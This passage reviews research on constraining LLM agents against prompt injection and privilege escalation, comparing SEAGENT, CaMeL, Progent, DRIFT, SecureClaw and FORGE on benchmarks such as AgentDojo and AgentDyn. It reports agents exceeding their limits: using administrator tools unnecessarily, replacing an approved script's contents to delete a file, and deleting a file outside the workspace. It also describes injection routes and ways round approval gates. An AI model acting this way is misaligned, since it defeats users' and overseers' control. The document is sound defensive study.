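Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs can't override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a system called SEAGENT. Each agent, tool and database has fixed labels that describe its security properties. SEAGENT tracks how information passes between them and checks that path against the rules. It then allows the next step, blocks it or asks the user.

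Ji and colleagues give the example of a smart home where guests can leave messages. The owner's agent has permission to read the messages and to open the front door. If a guest's message told the agent to open the door, reading the message and opening the door would both be within its permissions. A rule about the path to an action could still stop the agent from opening the door because the instruction came from a guest.

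SEAGENT also follows paths from one agent to another. This matters because an agent that lacks permission to take an action might persuade one that has it, which is another form of the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues report that SEAGENT stopped every attack in their benchmarks, with a low rate of false blocks in most settings.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. This is close to the necessity test in SkillScope, but they acknowledge that this set is usually not known in advance. SEAGENT's labels don't provide it, since they stay the same from one request to the next. Ji and colleagues also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. That assumption excludes the behavior seen on ToolPrivBench, where some models used administrator tools unnecessarily without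 an attacker influencing them.

For deep-work, a rule that blocked every path from private data to an external service would, like the rule about permitted readers in FIDES, block sends the user had requested. A rule that required the user's confirmation would work in both cases, as long as the user read the question.

### Dividing proposal, approval and execution

Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that the person who proposes a payment must not also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs approved actions, and an auditor periodically reviews the log. The gate uses fixed rules, so its decision on a given action doesn't depend on which model proposed it.

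An agent can submit an action as a structured record that names the operation and gives full file paths. The record is easier to check than a shell command, which an attacker can disguise in many ways. Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and the executor accepts each approval only once.

Jing added both restrictions after tests exposed problems. An early version checked the description of an action but not the file itself, so an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace its contents and run the new version. In two of seven such tests, a decoy file was deleted. In the deep-work example, the restriction would stop an agent from getting approval for a script that sends the report and then changing it to send a password file.

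Jing tested several versions on 117 attacks that disguised a dangerous command, and on 54 legitimate tasks:

| Version | Attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Check of the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox is part of the operating system and restricts where a program can write, however the command is phrased. The final version permitted 106 fewer attacks than direct execution. The simple text check accounts for 64 of that reduction, the sandbox for 27, and the other additions, including structured records, for only 15, although these attacks did not test the protection against changing a file after approval.

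The sandbox also caused all the refusals of legitimate tasks. Jing's model of the sandbox at first refused 11 of the 54 tasks, or 20.4 percent, but five were read-only operations that the model had wrongly treated as writes. The other six, or 11.1 percent, were real refusals. The gate classified some locations as safe that the sandbox did not let the agent write to, so the gate could approve an action that the sandbox then blocked. Because there were only 54 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.2 to 22.2 percent.

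The 7.7 percent figure also comes from the model of the sandbox. Jing separately reran attacks in the real sandbox, and five of the 66 usable cases (7.6 percent) had an effect. The two rates are close, but individual attacks often had different outcomes in the model and the real sandbox. In one case, the agent deleted a file outside its workspace because the file was on a different storage volume.

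The final version did worse on undisguised attacks, with a false-allow rate of 23.0 percent, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations in the benchmark. This may be partly because Jing counted an unanswered request for approval as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent might approve its own request.

The same assumption affects Jing's comparison with written rules. Three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were told to ask for approval before any dangerous action. By Jing's count, they permitted between 89.8 and 100 percent of a sample of the disguised attacks. But this count treats asking for approval, as the instruction required, as permitting the attack. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of all its answers, so its 100 percent doesn't mean that it always ignored the instruction.

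Jing designed both the system and the benchmark, and had submitted the paper for publication when it appeared online. The benchmark labels operations as normal or dangerous without considering what a user asked for, so it tests how well software can enforce a boundary but not whether the boundary fits the task.

The study also shows that an audit log can lose records without anyone noticing. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.7 percent of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.3 percent did. Making the processes write one at a time eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

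### Asking the user

Coding agents often ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. This makes the user part of the permission system, which is useful because the user knows what they wanted. A user who asked only to see a graph can refuse when the agent asks to send it to Alex.

A user can judge authorization more easily than necessity. If a coding agent asks to install a package, the user may have no objection but also no idea whether the task needs it. The wording of the question matters too. "Send report.png to Alex on Telegram?" is much easier to judge than "Run share.py?", even if both describe the same action.

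Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93 percent of permission requests, but this rate alone is consistent with either careful or careless review. Users made no mistakes if 93 percent of the requests were reasonable and they refused only the rest, but if they accepted 93 percent regardless of content, they would also have accepted about 93 percent of the excessive requests. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which requests were excessive, for instance by inserting some known examples and counting how many of them users refused.

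Asking users for approval less often could help them pay attention. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This figure was probably lower because many read-only tools were always allowed, and tasks with vaguer goals might produce more expansions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but someone reviewing policies for an experiment may be more careful than a user who is waiting for a task to finish.

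Many coding agents also let users approve a whole type of command for the future. This saves time, but it turns a decision about one task into a standing permission. If a user agrees to send one report on Telegram and chooses "don't ask again", the agent can make the unwanted send without checking the next time the user asks to see the graph. An approval that expired at the end of the task would avoid this.

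### What to combine and what to choose between

A guard and a permission system complement each other. The guard can skip the Telegram step when a user only wants to see a graph, which a standing permission can't do. If the model fails to apply the guard, file permissions and a sandbox still limit which records it can read and where it can send them.

Splitting a script also makes permissions more useful. After SkillScope separates deep-work's drawing code from its upload code, an administrator can let the drawing script read the session records without giving it network access. Blocking the original script's network access might have stopped the graph from appearing.

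Fixed plans and Progent's policies overlap much more, since both use a model to work out which calls a request needs. They conflict when the agent discovers a new step. A fixed plan blocks the step because it comes from outside data, whereas Progent can add it if the user approves. If both were used, the plan would still block the step after the user approved it, so a developer has to choose which one takes precedence.

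Even controls that serve different purposes can interfere with each other if their boundaries don't match, as Jing's gate and sandbox did. If two checks each wrongly refused 5 percent of legitimate tasks, independently, together they would refuse 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent. Deriving both checks from the same list of permitted files and destinations would prevent refusals caused by a mismatch, but a mistake in that list would then affect both.

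## What the constraints cost in completed tasks

A constraint can stop an agent from finishing a task by wrongly blocking an action, holding the agent to a plan that doesn't fit what it finds, or hiding information it needs. Most studies measure these effects together, by counting the tasks an agent completes with and without the constraint.

### What researchers count

Completion without attack is the share of ordinary tasks an agent finishes when the outside data contains no injection. Completion under attack is the share it finishes when an attacker has planted one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

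In runs under attack, the task completion rate and the attack success rate can add up to more than 100 percent, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In tests by Zhang and Lu on the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent using GPT-4o with no defence completed 61.31 percent of the users' tasks under attack, and 46.71 percent of the attacks succeeded. A system that refuses every call completes neither task, so it gets the best possible attack success rate, zero, without doing what users asked.

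A fall in completion doesn't measure false blocks. CaMeL, for example, can fail a task without refusing any call if its planner left out a step that the task turned out to need. Few studies count false blocks separately, but Jing did and found that a sandbox refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks. Completion rates also don't measure the share of high-impact actions that an agent takes without a person's approval.

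### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

Researchers have tested many of the systems described so far on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases in the version that most of the studies below use.

The AgentDyn study by Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing outside data. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan, and the benchmark will barely measure how much this limits the agent. Costa and colleagues classed more of the tasks as data-dependent, but a plan with branches can handle many of those without replanning.

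Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test the opposite case. All 60 tasks require replanning, and in each one the agent has to follow at least one instruction found in outside data.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| User tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Tasks that need replanning | 6 | 60 |
| Attack cases | 629 | 560 |
| Average steps per task | 3.49 | 7.10 |
| Average number of tools available | 19.87 | 33.33 |
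| Average number of applications per task | 1.38 | 3.17 |

In one AgentDyn scenario, an agent tries to upload code to a shared repository and gets a conflict message with instructions to either download the latest version first or force the upload and overwrite what is there. An agent that ignores all outside instructions gets stuck, but one that follows them still has to choose between downloading, which is fairly safe, and forcing the upload, which could destroy a colleague's work.

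AgentDyn also restricts where attackers can put their text. On one AgentDojo website, the injection appears in the main text, as if the site's harmless owner had written it. AgentDyn places web injections in advertising banners, which an outsider could plausibly buy.

### Results when every task needs replanning

Li and colleagues ran four systems that constrain an agent's tool calls, using twelve models. The table gives completion without attack for three of the models, with the attack success rate in brackets:

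| System | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.33% (37.80%) | 51.67% (20.61%) | 71.67% (0.87%) |
| Tool Filter | 8.33% (4.22%) | 1.67% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| CaMeL | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Progent | 6.67% (1.69%) | 25.00% (1.59%) | 16.67% (0.19%) |
| DRIFT | 30.00% (0.83%) | 36.67% (1.09%) | 28.33% (0.19%) |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the twelve models. This follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, because CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any outside data. Tool Filter failed for a similar reason, since it removed tools that looked irrelevant to the user's request but were needed later. Its best result, with GPT-4o, was 5 of 60 tasks.

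Progent can change its permissions during a task, but Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign them accurately across a large set of tools. Its mistakes built up over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. With each model in the table, DRIFT preserved more of the agent's ability to finish tasks than the other three systems did. It still stopped the agent from finishing many tasks because it judges later steps against its initial plan. Three people who wrote AgentDyn, including its first author, also developed DRIFT, so they may have set it up better than the other systems.

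DRIFT's effect on task completion varies so much between models that a developer can't assume a result for one will hold for another. Completion fell from 61.67 to 1.67 percent with GPT-5.1 but rose from 23.33 to 36.67 percent with Qwen3-235B, perhaps because a written plan helps a model that has trouble organizing a long task.

The benefit also varies by model. Under attack, DRIFT reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o completed by about 28 per hundred runs and prevented about 37 attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reduced completed tasks by about 44 per hundred runs but prevented less than one attack, because nearly all attacks on that model failed even without DRIFT. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore completed about 64 fewer tasks for each attack prevented.

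This doesn't show that newer models can do without constraints. The standard attack in AgentDyn is a fixed template that claims the malicious instruction is important, and Li and colleagues suspect that recent models were trained on it. When they adapted the attacks to each scenario, the success rate against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.9 to 3.0 percent. They acknowledge that even these attacks were weak against the latest models, so a skilled attacker might do considerably better.

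Some defences that don't restrict the agent's calls lost far fewer tasks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 55 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 10 percent for the ordinary Llama model, though about 9 percent of attacks still succeeded. Zhang and Lu report that ATrust, which filters what the agent reads, completed 63.33 percent with GPT-4o, ten percentage points more than with no defence, and that 4.37 percent of attacks succeeded. Agents can therefore complete many of AgentDyn's tasks under some protection, but neither of these defences guarantees anything about which calls the agent can make.

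### How small error rates build up

Longer tasks give a constraint more chances to refuse a call that the agent needs. Suppose a task requires *n* calls, the software wrongly refuses each one with probability *f*, and any refusal ends the task. If the refusals are independent, the share of otherwise successful tasks that survive is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-block rate of 2 percent and seven required calls, about the average length of an AgentDyn task, the agent would complete about 87 percent (0.98⁷) of the tasks it would otherwise finish. Keeping 95 percent would require a false-block rate below about 0.7 percent. A typical AgentDojo task has half as many steps, so at 2 percent the agent would still complete about 93 percent.

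You can also use the formula in reverse. DRIFT's fall from 53.33 to 30 percent with GPT-4o is what a false-block rate of about 8 percent per call would produce over seven calls. This only illustrates the size of the loss, because DRIFT's errors are probably not independent and tasks can fail for other reasons. Long tasks are hard even with no defence. On AgentDyn's attacked runs, undefended GPT-4o completed every two-step task but only 23.6 percent of tasks with more than ten steps.

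Assuming that any refusal ends the task is often too pessimistic. If the agent found another way after half of the false blocks, the effective false-block rate would be 1 percent, and about 93 percent of the seven-call tasks would still be completed.

Whether an agent recovers from a blocked action depends partly on the feedback it receives. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that keeps sensitive data outside the agent and carries out only the exact action a policy has approved. When the system refuses an action, it returns a reason and a safe alternative, such as saving a draft for the user to confirm. This feedback raised completion from 70 to 86 percent on a sample of 50 attacked tasks. On a sample of 30 from another benchmark, it raised completion from 40 to 66.7 percent, with about one extra tool call for every three tasks. No attack succeeded in either sample. The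 samples are small, and the experiment tested agents under attack, so the feedback might help more or less when an action is wrongly blocked in ordinary work.

### Systems compared on the same tasks

Ma and Schmid also compared SecureClaw with other systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 attack cases:

| System | Completed without attack | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
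| No defence | 70.10% | 47.22% | 31.48% |
| DRIFT | 59.79% | 52.78% | 2.38% |
| Progent | 60.8% | 53.6% | 3.82% |
| CaMeL | 29.9% | 31.0% | 0% |
| SecureClaw | 60.8% | 56.6% | 0.64% |

Their main runs used GPT-4o-mini. They ran Progent and CaMeL separately, using adapters to connect the developers' released code to the benchmark. They don't say which model they used for that comparison.

Three of the systems completed more tasks than an undefended agent when under attack, but fewer when there was no attack. An injection can distract an agent from the user's task, so blocking it may also help the agent finish that task. Anyone who looks only at attacked runs will therefore underestimate how much a constraint reduces task completion in everyday use, where most data presumably contains no injection.

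SecureClaw's lead over Progent in completed tasks is too small to mean much. It completed 356 attacked tasks to Progent's 337, but when Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw again, it completed only 331. The difference in successful attacks, 4 with SecureClaw and 24 with Progent, is more convincing because SecureClaw's second run had only one.

All four attacks that succeeded in SecureClaw's main run used actions that its policy allowed. In three, the agent acted on a person or account that the attacker had chosen, and in the fourth it changed the wrong object. A constraint that approves the exact action still depends on a policy that distinguishes the right recipient from the wrong one.

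FORGE shows how much the choice of rule can matter within one system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes how it records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, then checks that history against written rules before the action runs. For example, a rule can block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file.

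They compared two kinds of policy on AgentDojo with a baseline that only repeats the user's request to the agent:

| Version | Completed without attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a policy based on an action's history | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| With an information-flow control policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Attacks succeeded in 14.1 percent of runs with the repeated request alone and in 0.9 percent with the history-based policy. Agents completed about 29 fewer tasks per hundred under the information-flow policy than under the history-based one, and Palumbo and colleagues found no difference in security against these attacks beyond normal variation from run to run. The information-flow policy might still prevent attacks that AgentDojo doesn't include.

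The baseline here is strong. In Zhang and Lu's tests, repeating the request raised GPT-4o's task completion on AgentDojo from 70.86 to 88.81 percent. A constrained agent that completes far fewer tasks than this baseline might show a smaller loss when compared with an agent given the request only once.

Zhang and Lu also report CaMeL's completion without attack on AgentDojo for five models:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Percentage points lost |
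|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.61% | 32.16% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 33.88% | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.68% | 36.65% | 31 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.99% | 52.04% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.06% | 43.47% | 47 |

Kimi K2.5 completed the most tasks of these models without a defence, but it also had the largest drop with CaMeL. Qwen3-Coder had the smallest drop, perhaps because CaMeL's planner has to write a program and this model specializes in code. A better general model doesn't necessarily lose fewer tasks under a fixed plan, because the skills that help an agent adapt as it works are of little use once the plan is final.

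The headline figures that Sequeira and colleagues report for Agent-Sentry cover only the tasks an undefended agent completed and the attacks that succeeded against it, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the other figures here. If an undefended agent completes 60 percent of its tasks, allowing 95.1 percent of those successful runs would reduce its completion rate to about 57 percent. If 30 percent of attacks succeed against an undefended agent, blocking 94.3 percent of those successful attacks would reduce the attack success rate to about 1.7 percent.

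That would put Agent-Sentry among the best systems on both measures. But it allowed fewer benign runs when its rules came from other data, and the conversion assumes an agent would behave under Agent-Sentry as it did in the recordings.

### Why one system gets different scores

Published results differ even for an agent with no defence. DRIFT reports that GPT-4o-mini completed 63.55 percent of AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, and that 30.67 percent of attacks succeeded. Zhang and Lu report 66.61 and 44.29 percent, and Ma and Schmid report 70.10 and 31.48 percent. The results vary by about 7 percentage points for completion and 14 for successful attacks, so a smaller difference between two systems in different papers may not be caused by the systems themselves.

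Part of the spread comes from how researchers calculate the average. Ma and Schmid calculate one rate across all 97 tasks, while Zhang and Lu average the rates for the four areas. If an agent finishes all 10 tasks in one area and none of the 30 in another, the average of the two rates is 50 percent, but the agent has finished only 25 percent of the tasks.

Companies update models without renaming them, and a hosted model can answer identical requests differently. Researchers may also use another version of the benchmark or change the agent's instructions. CaMeL's results depend on whether researchers enable its policies on where data may go.

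Researchers usually write their own adapters to test rival systems. An adapter translates between the benchmark's tools and a system designed for something else, and a poor translation can make a good system fail. Ma and Schmid used other developers' code where they could, but for a rival called Faramesh they also had to write the policies. Faramesh enforces whatever policies it is given, so its attack success rate of 22.89 percent on AgentDojo partly reflects how well Ma and Schmid wrote them.

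The scoring method can affect the number of completed tasks as much as the adapter does. SecureClaw hides email addresses and account numbers from the agent behind labels such as EMAIL_REF_3. Trusted code puts the real values back before a tool runs and before the benchmark compares the answer with the expected text. Without this substitution, SecureClaw completed 282 attacked tasks instead of 331. Researchers who left the step out of their adapter would therefore report fewer completed tasks.

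A defense that works on one benchmark can fail on another. Using the same model, Ma and Schmid found that attacks on DRIFT succeeded 2.38 percent of the time on AgentDojo and 87.75 percent of the time on Agent Security Bench. Agent Security Bench used direct injections, which typically put the attacker's text in the request. DRIFT's planner treats the request as trusted, so an attack placed there probably becomes part of the plan.

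Agreement between papers can also be misleading. Most of the AgentDyn results that Zhang and Lu list for other defences match those of Li and colleagues to two decimal places. Zhang and Lu's AgentDojo figures for DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini also match the ones DRIFT's developers reported. Separate runs would almost never agree so exactly, so these are probably the same measurements reported twice.

### How much an attack has to cost

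CaMeL was the safest system in Ma and Schmid's comparison and completed the fewest tasks. Whether it is a better choice than Progent depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage each one does.

In the 629 attacked runs, 24 attacks succeeded against Progent and none against CaMeL. Progent completed 337 of the users' tasks and CaMeL completed 195, a difference of 142 tasks, or about 5.9 for each attack that succeeded against Progent. CaMeL is therefore preferable in these runs only if one successful attack does more harm than about six completed tasks do good. A single stolen password or fraudulent payment could easily do more harm than that.

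However, this calculation assumes that someone attacks the agent in every run. In the 97 runs without an attack, Progent completed 59 tasks and CaMeL completed 29, so CaMeL gave up 30 tasks and prevented nothing. Let *p* be the share of runs that contain an attack. The number of completed tasks that CaMeL gives up for each additional attack it prevents is:

[*p* × 142/629 + (1 − *p*) × 30/97] ÷ [*p* × 24/629]

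If 1 percent of runs contain an attack, CaMeL would complete about 800 fewer tasks than Progent for each additional attack it prevents. In 100,000 runs, it would prevent about 38 more attacks and complete about 30,800 fewer tasks. If 10 percent of runs contain an attack, it would complete about 79 fewer tasks for each additional attack prevented.

The same method gives a much lower ratio of lost tasks to prevented attacks when Progent is compared with no defence. At an attack rate of 1 percent, and assuming that both ran on the same model, Progent gives up about 33 completed tasks for each attack it prevents. The last few percentage points of security therefore require giving up far more tasks per prevented attack than the earlier gains, which provide most of the security.

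The ratio of 800 depends heavily on how good the attackers are. CaMeL's attack success rate of zero follows largely from its design, whereas Progent relies more on a model's judgment. If better attacks succeeded against Progent 20 percent of the time and nothing else changed, the ratio at an attack rate of 1 percent would fall to about 150. Attacks also differ in the harm they do. Losing 150 tasks to prevent one successful attack is probably not worthwhile for an agent that can only edit a calendar, but it may be well worthwhile for one that can transfer a company's money.

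Treating every failed task as equally bad is another simplification. A user can often do a failed task by hand, but an agent that stops halfway may leave a problem to fix, such as an order it has paid for without giving a delivery address.

### Work left for the user

Two agents can complete the same number of tasks but require very different amounts of work from their users. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes measuring autonomy as the share of high-impact actions an agent can take without human approval. It argues that strict enforcement may reduce the need for approvals, a benefit that completion rates don't measure.

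Suppose an agent takes 100 high-impact actions in a week. If its only protection is a model that usually detects injections, a cautious user has to approve all 100, and the agent's autonomy is zero. If the software instead tracks where data comes from, it might find that 70 of the actions depend only on trusted sources and run them without approval. The user then approves only 30, so the agent's autonomy is 70 percent. Both agents might complete 90 percent of their tasks, but the second interrupts its user less than a third as often.

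Fewer approvals help only if the actions that run without approval are safe. A developer could reach 100 percent autonomy by turning off all approval requests, and an agent could raise its autonomy score by avoiding high-impact actions, so the score is meaningful only alongside the rates of task completion and attack success. An action that depends only on trusted data can still be excessive, as with deep-work's message to Alex, and requiring fewer approvals would remove one of the user's chances to notice it.

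Benchmarks handle approval requests differently, which makes their completion rates hard to compare. In AgentDyn, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before requesting a one-time password, and failed the task because nobody answered, so Li and colleagues told every agent to complete its tasks without asking. DRIFT's developers had counted every approval request as refused, while Progent's usually counted every one as accepted. With an attentive user, DRIFT might complete more tasks than its published results suggest, and Progent might let fewer attacks succeed.

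Ma and Schmid set up their tests to automatically confirm requests that the policy had already allowed. When they checked how much this helped on AgentDojo, they found that SecureClaw had not asked for confirmation in any of the 726 runs, so the simulated user did not contribute to its completion rate there. This is true of few of the other results.

Constraints also take time and money. FORGE increased the median running time on AgentDojo by about 6 percent. In a smaller test of rules about secret files, the increase was 35 to 104 percent, partly because an agent must call the model again after a refusal.

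### Injected actions and excessive ones

AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether an agent carries out an action that an attacker has injected. They do not test for unneeded actions that come from a skill or from the model's own choices. If an agent used deep-work in one of these benchmarks, showed the user the graph and also sent it to Alex, the task would normally count as complete. The message would not change the attack success rate either, because sending the graph was not the attacker's goal, so a system could score 0 percent for attacks and still allow the message every time.

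The completion rates are also weak evidence of how much preventing that message would reduce task completion. A guard on one Telegram step doesn't restrict the rest of the agent's work, whereas CaMeL restricts every call. Agents finished all 249 tasks with SkillScope's guards, but this result can't be compared with CaMeL's 29 of 97 because the tasks were different, and SkillScope's tasks probably met the guards' conditions.

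Palumbo and colleagues came closest to testing a constraint on an agent's own mistakes. They used τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop and has to follow long written policies, with no attacker involved. They translated the policies into rules that FORGE could enforce. One rule, which is close to an authorization test for a single action, stops the agent from adding checked bags to a booking unless the customer has asked for them.

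Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks four times, both with and without FORGE. Their prompts included the written policies in both cases. Enforcing the policies with FORGE raised average completion from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for the shop. Presumably an agent that broke a policy would usually have failed the task anyway, and FORGE's refusal gave it a chance to correct itself.

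A constraint doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. But the researchers here translated a detailed policy into constraints, and the same policy defined what the agents should do. When a user asks for a graph in one sentence, a rule written from that sentence is more likely to forbid something the task needs.
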